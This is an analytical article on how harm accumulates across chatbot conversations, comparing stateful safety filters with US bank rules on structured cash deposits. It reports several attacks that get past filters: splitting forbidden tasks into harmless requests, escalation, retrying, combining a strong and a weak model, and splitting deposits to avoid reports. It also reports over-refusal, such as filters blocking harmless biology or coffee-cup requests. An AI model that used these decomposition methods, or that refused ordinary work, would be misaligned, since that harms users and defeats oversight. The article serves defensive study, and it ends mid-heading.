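# Risk that accumulates across a conversation when every message looks acceptable

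## How a conversation can be harmful when no message in it is

Companies that offer chatbots built on large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, put safety filters around them. Most filters check one exchange at a time, reading the user's message, the model's answer, or both, and then allow or block it. A conversation can therefore pass the filter at every step and still give the user something the company forbids, such as a stranger's home address worked out from a handful of harmless details. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) calls this conversational risk accumulation. Catching it requires adding up risk across messages, so someone has to decide what to count, which messages to include, and at what total to step in.

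### Scores, thresholds and errors

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it. A session is all the turns in one conversation, in order. The usual filter is a classifier, a program that scores how likely a piece of text is to break a policy, often from 0 to 1. The threshold is the score at which the system acts by refusing, warning or passing the case to a person. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on the filters that Anthropic builds for its Claude models, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) chose the threshold based on how many refusals they could tolerate. They ran a classifier over WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, and set the threshold so that it would refuse 0.1% of that traffic.

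Wherever the threshold is set, the filter will miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones. Recall is the share of harmful cases it catches, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases it flags. In *Peak + Accumulation*, Corll (2026) tested a rule for scoring whole conversations on 588 attacks and 10,066 harmless conversations. The rule caught 534 of the attacks (90.8% recall) and flagged 121 of the harmless conversations (a 1.20% false positive rate). Lowering the threshold generally raises both rates. False positives affect ordinary people. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes filters that moved users to a less capable model when they asked about lab results or symptoms, and an update that cut such biology-related switches by about 85%.

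A false positive rate means little unless its unit is stated. Corll's is measured per conversation. If a filter instead wrongly flags one harmless turn in 1,000, and its mistakes are independent, it will interrupt about 2% of harmless 20-turn sessions. It will also interrupt about 45% of people who hold one such session a day for a month at least once.

A per-turn check uses only the current turn. A stateful monitor also uses a stored record of earlier turns, which may be the full text, a summary or just a running number.

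### A definition in three parts

Mishra and colleagues define the problem by comparing these two kinds of filter. Let g be a risk score computed from one turn alone, with a turn threshold τ. Let G be a score for the same turn that also takes the earlier turns as input, with a session threshold θ. Risk has accumulated in a session when:

1. the session as a whole violates a policy;
2. the highest per-turn score stays below the turn threshold (max g < τ);
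3. some score computed with the history reaches the session threshold (max G ≥ θ).

A user might give an assistant the name of a private person and ask, over several turns, what she teaches, at which school, on which days she trains with her running club, and which park her new house faces. Together, the answers identify her house, but each turn might have a risk score of at most 0.2, below a per-turn threshold of 0.7.

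The first condition holds if the provider forbids helping people locate private individuals. It depends on facts that the pattern of questions does not contain. Much the same questions would make a history lesson if they were about Marie Curie instead of the teacher. Mishra and colleagues used public historical figures this way to create harmless counterparts in their test set.

The second condition holds because 0.2 is below the turn threshold of 0.7. It would fail if the user asked outright for the address, assuming the classifier works. Whether it holds also depends on the classifier and its threshold. If the turn threshold were lowered to 0.15, the session would no longer meet the definition, but the filter would also stop parents who ask where their child's teacher used to work.

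The third condition requires a score that takes earlier messages into account. Mishra and colleagues keep a list of attributes for each person mentioned in a session: name, employer, role, location, schedule and contact details. A very simple score would be the share of those six that the model has disclosed. It rises by a sixth with each new kind of fact and passes a session threshold of 0.6 at the fourth, which is the park.

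As written, though, this condition is too easy to satisfy. It requires only that some scoring function exist, so a function that returns 1 for every session would qualify. The condition must also require the same score to stay below the threshold in nearly all harmless sessions. It then means that the history contains information about harm that no single turn contains.

Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, produced such cases with real image generators. They adapted 55 hateful stories from posts on the message board 4chan into series of two to five image requests, each for an ordinary-looking scene. In one series, a newsreader presents a cat as a pet in Europe, and the last panel presents it as food in China. Each of the five generators completed more than 80% of the stories. Dedicated image-safety models caught at most 34.9% of the finished hateful sets,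 while a monitor that read the user's prompts as they accumulated caught 97.3% of hateful sessions, with a false positive rate of 1.82% per session. Some of that gap may arise because the image-safety models worked from pictures and the monitor from text.

*NEXUS* (2026) offers a tighter comparison, testing a rule-based safety layer for AI agents that use tools on 120 scripted sessions, with and without memory. Without memory, the system flagged none of the 95 turns at which a session became unsafe. When it kept a record of the data already exposed, the permissions gained, the unsafe attempts so far and the running cost, it flagged all 95 and let all 25 legitimate sessions through. However, the items in the record match the scripted attacks rather closely, and with only 25 legitimate sessions, the true false positive rate could still be around 10%. The experiment is therefore good evidence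 that missing memory can be the only reason a system misses unsafe turns, but weak evidence about how well the record would work against other attacks.

### Four things that build up

In the teacher's case, released information accumulates, as it does when a user splits a harmful task into acceptable requests. At least three other things can also grow over a session while each message stays acceptable.

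A conversation can provide evidence about the user's purpose that no single message does. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) explains that a request that looks ordinary by itself can mean something else after earlier signs of distress or harmful intent. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, a scheme that defrauds advertisers with fake clicks, and one click isn't enough to tell which.

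The model's willingness to comply can also change. When a user recasts a refused request as hypothetical, then as research, the replies may shift from refusal towards partial help. This happens because the model bases each reply on the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier concessions. Willingness can also fall. *The Violation State* (2026) describes sessions in which an earlier copyright violation led ChatGPT to refuse harmless requests, such as one for a picture of a coffee cup, that it accepted in a new conversation. Mishra and colleagues measure willingness separately from disclosure, as the trend in refusals over recent turns.

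Finally, a series of acceptable answers can harm the user. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) imagine someone who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted, and gets a sympathetic, plausible and permitted answer each time. They offer this as an illustration and give no evidence of how often it happens. They also insist that length and repetition are not harms in themselves, so an assessment has to name an adverse outcome and then look for it. Much of that outcome occurs in the person's life and does not appear in the transcript.

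These quantities must be calculated differently, and the difference between the first two matters most. Information released needs a budget, which is a cap on the total a user may receive, and each turn uses up some of it. The teacher's address is equally exposed whether the user is a stalker or a careless florist. The total can only rise, because a friendly turn afterwards does not take a fact back. Since the user can scroll up to reread old disclosures, it looks like a mistake to let them fade from the record of this quantity, as Mishra and colleagues suggest doing to save memory in very long sessions.

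Evidence that a user intends misuse can weaken as well as strengthen during a conversation, so it has to be weighed as evidence. The standard method starts with the odds that a session is an attempt at misuse and, at each turn, multiplies them by how much more likely a misuser is to send that message than another user is. Suppose one session in 10,000 is misuse, and a misuser is twice as likely to send each message. If the turns count as independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. The probability of misuse rises from 0.01% to about 9%, so the user is still probably innocent. A message that harmless users are just as likely to send leaves the odds unchanged.

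A user can collect dangerous information without giving any evidence of bad intent, and can give that evidence without collecting any information. Someone who asks only what harmless users also ask may collect every piece of a forbidden whole without changing the odds that they mean harm, and only a budget on the total information given will stop them. Someone who announces a plan to hurt a neighbour in the first turn has raised those odds a long way before receiving anything. Stopping a harmless user because of a budget withholds some help, while stopping the same user because of an evidence test comes close to an accusation.

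### What accumulation is not

Many long, harmful sessions are not cases of accumulation. In the simplest kind, one message is openly harmful, perhaps after an hour of small talk. A good per-turn check would flag that message, so the session fails the second condition. If the check misses it, the remedy is a better check.

A model can also become less reliable as its context grows. Models used as monitors have this problem too, and can miss an action deep in a long transcript that they would flag in a short one. In these cases the harmful turn is recognisable by itself and the history only makes it harder to detect, so checking each turn separately may work better than having a monitor read the whole transcript.

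The effect of repeated tries is harder to tell apart from accumulation. Models can answer the same request differently each time, so a user who gets a refusal can ask again. Corll reports that Yang and colleagues found in 2025 that multi-turn jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety training) succeed about as often as repeated attempts at a single-turn attack would. If each try independently has a 5% chance of working, repetition alone raises the chance of at least one success to 64% over 20 tries.

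One way to tell the cases apart is to send the last message by itself in a new session. If the user had kept trying until an attempt worked, the message would be as likely to get the whole harmful answer as it was before. In the teacher's case, the model would only name a park. If the earlier turns had made the model less likely to refuse, it would go back to refusing.

A high success rate for multi-turn attacks does not by itself show that anything accumulated. The distinction also matters for defence. Reducing the chance of success per try from 5% to 1% lowers the chance that at least one of 20 tries succeeds from 64% to 18%. The same improvement makes no difference in the teacher example, because the model had no reason to refuse any of those questions. A monitor can usefully count near-identical requests, but that count measures repeated attempts rather than the accumulation of pieces.

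### The case for checking one turn at a time

Per-turn checks can work well. Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, which scored the user's input and the model's output separately, cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% in a test that *Exstill* (2026) reports used 10,000 synthetic attempts. A provider with no such filter should probably build one before working on subtler risks.

They can also require very little computation. Corll's software matches text patterns and takes microseconds per request, whereas by Corll's estimate a call to a language model adds 100 to 500 milliseconds. The work per turn also does not grow as the conversation gets longer. Over a 20-turn session, a monitor that rereads the transcript at every turn reads 210 turns (1 + 2 + … + 20), while a per-turn check reads 20, although storing intermediate computations can remove much of the difference.

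Checking each turn separately also helps with privacy, because the system can discard a turn after scoring it. Mishra and colleagues list cost, delay and the need to send full transcripts to an outside company among the drawbacks of using a commercial language model as the judge. A per-turn refusal is also easy to explain, since the system can point to what the user just wrote. If it instead refuses a thirteenth question because of a running total, and all thirteen were acceptable on their own, it is much harder to explain why without also telling the user how to stay under the total.

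Making a classifier more accurate does not help it catch this kind of harm if it scores each message alone. A house-hunter and a stalker may ask the question about the park in exactly the same words. Both then get the same score, so any threshold either blocks both or lets both through. Sumers and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring. They note that patterns that do harm only in aggregate are difficult to see once a classifier has reduced each interaction to a number.

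Cascades have the same gap. To save money, many providers run a cheap screen on all traffic and a stronger classifier only on what the screen flags. In one system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, the screen flagged about 10% of traffic. If every turn in a conversation looks harmless to the screen, the stronger classifier never runs on that conversation.

The distinction between per-turn and stateful filters is not sharp, however. A filter that receives the whole transcript at every turn is already stateful, even if it keeps no score, because the transcript contains the earlier turns. Cunningham and colleagues built their newer classifiers to judge each part of a reply in its full conversational context. Mishra and colleagues point out that Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, two openly available safety models, also read multi-turn conversations. This weakens the argument that stateful filters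 add too much overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* (2026) reports about 1% extra computation and refusals on 0.05% of harmless queries for a system that uses context. But the people attacking that system were looking for jailbreaks that would extract answers about weapons, so the results don't show how well it would detect the combined risk of small disclosures that are each permitted.

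Such a filter also retains information only within one session, so opening a new chat resets it. In *The Violation State*, repeated copyright violations across more than 30 ChatGPT sessions produced no warnings and no extra scrutiny, and each new conversation began with the same safety behaviour as the last. The study observed ChatGPT only from outside, so it could have missed a slower system working at the account level. Four months later, OpenAI described safety summaries, short factual notes that carry warning signs about suicide, self-harm or violence from one conversation to later ones for a limited time. OpenAI also worked to improve how its cybersecurity safeguards for GPT-6 Astra handle context across conversations.

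## Cash deposits split to avoid a report, and what the comparison shows

Banks in the United States have dealt with a similar problem. Since 1972 they have had to report large cash transactions to the government, and some customers have responded by splitting their cash into amounts too small to report, a practice called structuring. Congress, the courts and government auditors have documented the results, including the harm to people who had done nothing else wrong.

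### What a bank has to add up

A bank must file a currency transaction report whenever a customer deposits, withdraws or exchanges more than $10,000 in cash. The report does not imply wrongdoing. It goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, where police and tax investigators can search for it. The bank has 15 days after the transaction to file, according to *Currency Transaction Reporting*, from the FFIEC, the council of US banking regulators. The bank must also check the identity of the person at the counter against a driving licence or similar document, and may not write "known customer" on the form. It must record the tax number of whoever the cash is for.

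A customer could avoid this rule by splitting the cash into two deposits. *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, therefore requires a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank must combine transactions from all its domestic branches. It totals cash in and cash out separately, and counts money deposited at night or over a weekend on the next business day.

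Suppose a customer deposits $9,000 in cash at one branch and $4,000 at another on the same day. Her total for the day is $13,000, and the bank must report it if it knows that both deposits are hers. The following week she deposits $9,000 a day on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. That is $27,000, more than twice as much, but no single day's total exceeds $10,000, so the bank files no currency report.

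The three deposits may still be a crime. *§ 1010.314 Structured transactions*, in the same code, forbids structuring cash transactions to evade the report. The definition of structuring, which the research service QuickCEN reprints, covers any amount of cash, at one or more banks, on one or more days. It does not require a total above $10,000 at any one bank on any one day.

Whether a series of smaller deposits is illegal depends on the depositor's purpose. A café owner who takes in $9,000 a day and banks it each afternoon has done nothing illegal. Someone who sells a boat for $27,000 in cash and spreads the deposits over three days to keep the bank from reporting them has committed a felony, even though the money is lawful. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten in aggravated cases, according to FindLaw's copy of *§ 5324. Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement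 prohibited*. Splitting deposits for this purpose is a crime even if it fails. If the customer with $13,000 used two branches in the hope that the bank would not connect the deposits, she broke the law even though the bank did connect them and filed its report.

A bank must also file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that transactions totalling at least $5,000 are designed to evade the currency report. It generally has 30 days to file after first noticing the facts, or 60 if it cannot yet name a suspect, according to FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025).

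The currency report depends on the total within a fixed window, regardless of the customer's purpose, so a computer can do most of the checking. The suspicion report has a lower dollar threshold and can cover more than one day, but somebody has to judge what the customer was trying to do. This resembles the earlier distinction between counting what a user has received and weighing evidence about what the user intends.

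### How splitting became a crime

For years it was unclear whether customers who split cash deposits to avoid a report had done anything illegal. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 allowed the Treasury to require reports from everyone involved in a transaction, but the Treasury's regulations required them only from banks.

The gap mattered in a case before the First Circuit (1985), a federal appeals court. In November 1980 a customer bought three cheques from one bank in a single day for a total of more than $25,000, then nine more by 1 December for another $75,000. No cheque exceeded $10,000. Prosecutors charged the customer but not the bank. The court reversed the conviction because neither the statute nor the regulations warned customers that they had to reveal a split. The judges wrote that if the government wanted such a duty, it should "require so in plain language".

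One judge agreed with the result but treated the first day separately. Someone who buys an $8,500 cheque on Monday and another on Tuesday avoids creating a duty to report, but someone who buys three on one day, from two branches and from different tellers at one of them, may be hiding a duty that already exists. The same difference applies to a chatbot that keeps a running total for each user. A user who waits for the total to reset keeps each period's total low, while one who opens a second account hides activity within the same period. Only getting better at linking accounts that belong to the same person helps with the second account.

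Other appeals courts disagreed with one another. A U.S. Department of Justice brief lists decisions from the Fifth and Eleventh Circuits that supported prosecution, and others from the Seventh, Eighth and Ninth that sided with the First. Congress settled the question in 1986 by making structuring an offence in itself. As an example of the offence, a Senate report described a person who turns $18,000 into two $9,000 cashier's cheques, at two banks or on two days, so that no bank will report it. The judge had reached the opposite conclusion about the very similar Monday and Tuesday case.

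The new statute left open how much a customer had to know to be guilty. The defendant in *Ratzlaf v. United States*, decided by the U.S. Supreme Court in 1994, was a gambler who owed a Nevada casino $160,000 and came back with $100,000 in cash. The casino explained that it had to report cash payments above $10,000, then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. He bought cashier's cheques for less than $10,000 each from several banks. He admitted he had meant to avoid the reports but argued that he had not known this was illegal.

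The justices held, by five votes to four, that the government had to prove he did know, since the penalty clause applied only to people who broke the law "willfully". Justice Ginsburg wrote for the majority that people may split cash for reasons that are not wicked. A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to make a tax audit less likely. Someone else might fear that a bank's report would attract burglars, or want to hide their wealth from a former spouse. The four dissenters replied that anyone who sets out to defeat a reporting rule already knows that the law regulates large cash transactions, so the offence would not catch people unawares.

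After the ruling, many pending prosecutions collapsed because investigators had never gathered evidence of what defendants knew about the law, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*. Congress reversed its effect that September by removing the word "willfully" from the offence. Prosecutors now have to show that a person structured transactions, knew about the bank's duty to report and meant to evade it. Justice Ginsburg's shopkeeper would be guilty under this rule, because US law now punishes the evasion whether or not the report would have exposed any other wrongdoing.

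### How many reports anyone reads

The Treasury set the $10,000 reporting threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. That sum had the same purchasing power as about $72,880 in 2023, according to *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. In real terms, the threshold is now about a seventh of what it was, so the rule covers much smaller transactions. Banks, casinos and other businesses filed 12.9 million reports in the 2002 fiscal year and 20.9 million in 2023.

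Investigators open very few of these reports. Of more than 167 million from fiscal years 2014 to 2023, law enforcement agencies had opened about 5.4% through FinCEN's search portal by the end of the period. They had had less time to open the newer reports, but even among those from 2014 the share was only 7.6%. These figures can understate use, because investigators can read some details in the search results without opening a report, and overstate it, because they can download thousands of reports at once without reading them. Several agencies also keep their own copies of the database, which the portal figures don't cover. When GAO combined data from the portal and agencies' internal systems, it found that agencies had opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports during 2023.

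Investigators mostly search the reports for people they already suspect, so the collection can be useful even if most reports are never opened. An estimated 91% of the agencies with direct access called the reports important to their work, but about 64% said they could have worked about as efficiently with suspicious activity reports on matters other than structuring. From 2020 to 2022, the tax agency's criminal investigators traced an average of about 35 cases a year to currency reports. Few other agencies keep such counts.

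The reporting rule may also help by changing how criminals behave. Many officials told GAO that criminals who try to stay below the threshold make themselves easier to notice. In each fiscal year from 2019 to 2023, financial institutions recorded more than 900,000 instances of structuring in suspicious activity reports, and agencies opened such reports more than 450,000 times a year through 2022. These figures support the claim that the threshold produces leads, but they don't show how many of those leads involved someone hiding another crime.

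Adding up transactions has been harder than the regulation suggests. To notice that one person has made three small deposits for a business, a bank has to identify that person each time, before it knows whether the total will matter. Some banks record everyone who hands over cash, one does so only from $500, and three large banks told GAO they do not collect depositors' details below $10,000. The duty to aggregate depends on what a bank knows, so a bank that asks fewer questions may have less to report. One large bank, by contrast, had reports that named more than 750 people. Officials said very large reports could combine unrelated transactions and make the money harder to follow.

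The cost per report is small, though banks' estimates are higher than the government's. FinCEN's estimates imply about $3.40 per report, or roughly $71 million for all 2023 reports. Several banks and credit unions put the cost between $10 and $81 per report, because staff review many reports by hand.

### Seizures based on a pattern

The currency report does little harm to an innocent depositor, but enforcement of the structuring offence has done much more, because the government may seize money involved in a violation. *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), examined a random sample of investigations from fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which agents had seized assets mainly for structuring. The auditors could determine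 the nature of the money in 278 of them. In 252 of those 278 (91%), they found no evidence that the money came from crime or had been used in another crime.

The IRS identified tax violations in 21 of those 252 cases. In the other 231, the government kept $17.1 million. Most of the owners ran businesses that handle a lot of cash, such as shops, restaurants and petrol stations. Agents had relied mainly on the pattern of deposits to obtain the seizure warrants, and usually interviewed the owners only after taking the money. Owners gave a realistic explanation in 54 investigations, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that agents had considered it.

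The 91% comes only from cases that led to seizures, and some prosecutors had encouraged quick seizures and settlements, so it does not measure the share of innocent people among all who split deposits. Structuring is also illegal even when the money comes from a lawful source. Accounting Today's *IRS seized funds from lawful activity when pursuing anti-structuring cases* reported that Richard Weber, who led the IRS's criminal investigators, made this point in reply. TIGTA itself thought many of the deposit patterns were compelling and might indicate tax avoidance.

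Still, the seizure programme was meant to disrupt criminal enterprises, and a pattern of deposits just below the reporting threshold was a poor way to find them. Agents had evidence that somebody was probably avoiding a report, but acted as though they had evidence of a more serious crime. In October 2014 the IRS stopped pursuing legally earned money except in exceptional circumstances, and in 2016 it began writing to people whose money it had seized to explain how to ask for it back. In 2019 Congress passed a law limiting such seizures by the IRS.

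### Changes since 2025

On 9 October 2025, FinCEN and four banking regulators said that a bank does not have to file a suspicious activity report merely because a customer's transactions are at or near $10,000. The bank needs some reason to suspect that the customer designed them to avoid the currency report. FinCEN presented this as a clarification of existing rules and left banks free to use suitable automated monitoring. Software can therefore still flag a run of $9,500 deposits for an employee to review, but the run alone does not oblige the bank to report anyone. The agency said banks should not spend resources on reports that give investigators nothing they need.

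A customer's behavior might also be a reason for suspicion. Many bank and credit union representatives told GAO that some customers who seem uncomfortable about giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it into smaller ones. This behavior is much better evidence of an attempt to avoid the report than the amounts are, but it is still poor evidence of laundering, because some people simply dislike sharing personal details.

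FinCEN has tried a far lower reporting threshold in one region. In March 2025 it ordered money services businesses (which cash cheques, exchange currency and send money abroad) in 30 ZIP codes near the Mexican border to report cash transactions above $200. It raised the threshold to $1,000 in September.

The national reporting threshold was still $10,000 in the Code of Federal Regulations in August 2026, though the dispute over it has continued. GAO calculated that raising it to $20,000 would have removed 65% of the reports filed in 2023, and that adjusting it fully for inflation would have removed at least 90%. Most of the banks and credit unions interviewed wanted an increase. An estimated 76% of law enforcement agencies thought an increase would harm their ability to fight crime, and about half thought a lower threshold would help them. GAO recommended that FinCEN reduce the number of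 unused reports, perhaps by raising the threshold or exempting more customers, and FinCEN agreed.

In November 2026, FinCEN and the Federal Reserve withdrew a proposal to lower a different cutoff, the one for keeping records of some cross-border transfers, from $3,000 to $250, as EconoTimes' *FinCEN and Fed Withdraw $250 Cross-Border Transfer Proposal* reported. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* described the proposal as controversial and six years old.

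### Deposits and conversations compared

A bank's daily total and a chatbot's session score both combine acts that would be acceptable on their own. Whether the lessons from banking apply to chatbots depends on five premises.

| Premise | Cash deposits | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| What is added | Dollars, with separate totals for cash in and cash out | Facts disclosed, evidence of intent or risk scores, with no common unit |
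| Time window | One business day for the currency report; no fixed period for structuring | Often one session, though some systems carry information into later ones |
| Identity | Official documents and tax numbers, although banks may still fail to connect transactions | Usually an account, which may not correspond to one verified person |
| Purpose | Irrelevant to the currency report and essential to the offence | Irrelevant to how much the answers reveal; a monitor must infer it from the messages |
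| Consequence | The bank takes the deposit and reports it later; investigation or seizure may follow | The model answers or refuses immediately; the provider may review the account later |

#### Where the comparison holds

People split their activity to stay under a threshold when they know where it is. Ratzlaf started buying small cheques after a casino employee explained the reporting rule. A chatbot provider does not have to publish its threshold, but users can learn roughly where it is by noticing which requests the model refuses, so secrecy helps only until they have had enough practice. Secrecy also leaves honest users unable to tell what they should avoid. The First Circuit found a similar problem in the early law on deposits, which did not give people fair warning.

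A fixed window, whatever its length, limits how quickly something can build up but not how much builds up over time. A customer could deposit exactly $10,000 in cash on each of 250 business days and place $2.5 million in one bank in a year without a currency report. Limiting the speed is probably still useful against criminals who need to move a lot of money soon, but it does much less to protect the teacher in the earlier example. If a user needs five facts to find her house and the system deletes its record of each day's facts overnight, the user can get all five by asking for one a day.

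Lawmakers kept the daily total but also made it an offence to split deposits to avoid a report, over any length of time. Chatbot providers could combine rules in a similar way, with an automatic limit inside each session and a slower review of behaviour across sessions. OpenAI's safety summaries, which carry warning signs from one conversation into later ones, are closer to a bank's report of suspicious activity than to the daily total.

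The third similarity is that a total doesn't show purpose. The café owner and the boat seller both deposit $27,000 in three days. A worried parent and a stalker can likewise receive the same number of facts, so the count can justify limiting answers but not suspending someone for misuse. The seizures show how an agency can slip from using a total to justify a precaution to using it to justify a penalty.

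Evidence of evasion deserves similar caution. Someone who rewords a question after a refusal is plainly trying to get past the filter, but the filter may have been wrong. Anthropic's biology safeguards used to interfere with questions about lab results and symptoms. The structuring statute punishes every attempt to avoid a report. If a similar rule punished every attempt to get around a refusal, it would also punish people who only wanted their test results explained.

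#### Where it breaks down

Deposits of $9,000 and $4,000 always total $13,000, but how much two facts reveal together depends on whether they overlap or reinforce one another. Suppose a town has 100,000 homes, and each of two clues about the teacher fits 1,000 of them. If the clues are unrelated, only about ten homes will fit both. If both merely describe the same neighbourhood, 1,000 homes may still fit. A counter that awards one point per clue gives two points in each case, although one user has almost found the house and the other has learned hardly anything from the second clue. Any budget on information has to account for this difference, and the banking rules don't show how.

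Splitting cash deposits also tends to create a visible pattern. A run of $9,500 deposits, each just under the reporting threshold, is odd enough to prompt a question, even if it does not prove anything. A user who splits a harmful task into requests that harmless users also make may produce no such pattern. Investigators' claim that the reporting rule makes criminals easier to notice therefore may not apply to chatbots.

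Banks struggle to tell when several people are acting for one customer, even though they inspect identity documents, and the problem is worse for chatbot providers. Ratzlaf later gave cash to three other people so that they could buy more cheques for him. According to the FFIEC, banks presume that separately incorporated businesses are independent even if they have a common owner, and combine their transactions only if the facts suggest otherwise, such as shared staff or one business repeatedly paying the other's bills. Chatbot providers often know less about their users than banks do, and learning more would mean collecting personal details from everyone to connect a few. Some bank customers already find that intrusive when they are depositing thousands of dollars, and they would probably object more if they only wanted to ask a question.

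The timing of the decision is probably the most important difference. A bank can accept the cash, file its report up to 15 days later and let investigators trace the money if they need to, so the system can produce 20.9 million reports a year, most of them about lawful activity, without stopping ordinary commerce. A language model has to decide before it answers. A wrongful refusal immediately denies the user help. If the model gives out an address it should have withheld, a later report can't undo the disclosure. A false positive rate that banks tolerate for paperwork could therefore be far too high for refusals.

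Providers can still copy the bank's approach when the harm is gradual or repeated. In the click-farm case that Sumers and colleagues describe, a review after the first thousand clicks could prevent the next million. When the last answer completes something dangerous, a review the following day can identify the user and perhaps limit further harm, but the user already has the answer.

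## Harmful tasks split into acceptable requests

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a forbidden task into requests that are each acceptable, then combines the answers. The attacker usually combines them on their own computer, so the provider sees only the individual requests and answers.

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, set three conditions that a task must meet before they use it to test defences:

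1. the service refuses the task when someone asks for it directly;
2. the attacker's own model cannot complete it without the service;
3. that model can split it into two or more requests that a per-turn check should allow, none of which is enough alone, although the answers together are.

If the second condition did not hold, the attacker would not need the service. The word "should" in the third condition rules out requests that pass only because the attacker has disguised them. Genuine pieces are requests that harmless users also make, like the earlier question about the park.

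### How it differs from an escalating conversation

In an escalating conversation, the user starts with something innocent and moves in small steps towards a request that the model would have refused at the start. The transcript can look much like a decomposition attack because it is long and mostly harmless. But the escalation succeeds only if the model writes something forbidden. *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) points out that a filter on the model's output can block that answer, however the user led up to it. An output filter can also block the answer when an attacker splits a forbidden word into fragments to get past an input filter, because the answer is still forbidden.

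In a decomposition attack, every answer can be acceptable on its own. A strict reviewer who saw the session's answers one at a time, in random order, might approve them all, and would be right to, given what each one contains. If the conversation had escalated instead, the same reviewer would reject at least one answer.

### What the attacker wants, and how much leaks

Glukhov and colleagues describe two kinds of attacker. A security adversary wants the model to produce a particular forbidden output. Each attempt either succeeds or fails, depending on whether the output belongs to the forbidden set, and a model is secure if no prompt ever succeeds. An inferential adversary wants to know the answer to a forbidden question, whichever texts it comes from. This attacker can succeed partially, by becoming more confident of the answer without being certain. A provider that counts only forbidden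 outputs could record no failures even if inferential adversaries learned everything they wanted.

To measure the second kind of success, let p_before be the probability that the attacker gives to the correct forbidden answer before using the model, and p_after the probability afterwards. The leakage is:

p_after × log(p_after / p_before)

Suppose a stalker knows that the teacher from the earlier example lives on one of four streets and gives each a 25% chance. After several harmless-looking answers, the stalker is 75% sure of the right street. The leakage is 0.75 × ln(0.75/0.25), or about 0.82. If the answers had only repeated what the stalker already knew, the probability would have stayed at 25% and the leakage would have been zero.

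The logarithm alone can mislead because it measures only how many times larger the belief has become. A rise from 10% to 90% and a rise from 0.1% to 0.9% are both ninefold, so each has a logarithm of about 2.2, even though the first attacker now nearly knows the answer and the second would still almost certainly be wrong. Multiplying the logarithm by the final belief separates the two cases, giving about 1.98 for the first and 0.02 for the second.

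Because of the weighting, the sum of the leakage scores for each turn can differ from the leakage over the whole conversation. If one answer takes the stalker from 25% to 50% and the next from 50% to 75%, the two steps score 0.35 and 0.30, a total of 0.65, but the leakage from start to finish is 0.82. A monitor would have to compare the end with the beginning instead of summing the steps, and any bound on leakage over many answers has to account for how the answers relate to one another.

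A provider also cannot see what a user believes. The measure works in experiments because the attacker is another language model, and researchers can read the probability it assigns to each possible answer. The measure is therefore better suited to testing a model before release than to scoring live conversations.

### The first experiments

Glukhov and colleagues tested their attack on questions from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice benchmark used as an indirect measure of dangerous knowledge. They chose biology and chemistry questions that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe, and used the same classifier to filter all of the target model's inputs and outputs. A small attacker model wrote sub-questions, collected the target's answers and chose an option. For comparison, the same small model ran PAIR, an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting a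 prompt until the target complies.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, splitting the question leaked an average of 0.95 in biology and 0.48 in chemistry, compared with 0.43 and 0.32 for the jailbreak. With Llama 3.1 8B, splitting leaked 0.59 and 0.38, compared with 0.28 and 0.16. A leakage of 0.95 is equivalent to an attacker going from a 25% guess to being about 81% sure. Splitting also triggered the filter less often. In biology, Mistral's splitting attacks drew an average of 0.34 flags each, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak, over about six exchanges. Splitting's advantage in leakage was statistically clear in three of the four comparisons, but in chemistry with Mistral it could easily have been chance.

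These results come from models that are now several generations old. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, also found that Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of WMDP questions without refusing, so an attacker could have asked those models the questions directly instead of splitting them up.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, divided the work differently, between a strong model and a weak one. They observed that many harmful tasks combine a difficult but harmless part with an easy but harmful one. A strong model that refuses harmful requests can do the first part, and a weak model that refuses little can do the second. In one test the attacker wanted a working program with a deliberate security hole. Claude 3 Opus wrote a secure version, and a weaker model then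 altered it. GPT-4 judged whether the result both worked and contained the hole.

Across 300 such tasks, Claude 3 Opus never succeeded alone, because it refused. Llama 2 70B succeeded 2% of the time in one attempt and 3.3% when it did both parts itself. The two models together succeeded 42.7% of the time. The gain was much smaller when the weaker model already succeeded more often alone. Mixtral 8x7B succeeded 25.3% of the time alone and at most 31.3% with help.

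A monitor that remembered every conversation perfectly would have found nothing wrong in this experiment. Claude received one ordinary programming exercise per task and gave a good answer, so there was no series of requests to add up. In a second method, the weak model invented several related harmless tasks for the strong one to solve and learned from the solutions, which at least leaves the provider a series of requests to examine.

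### Two test sets from 2025

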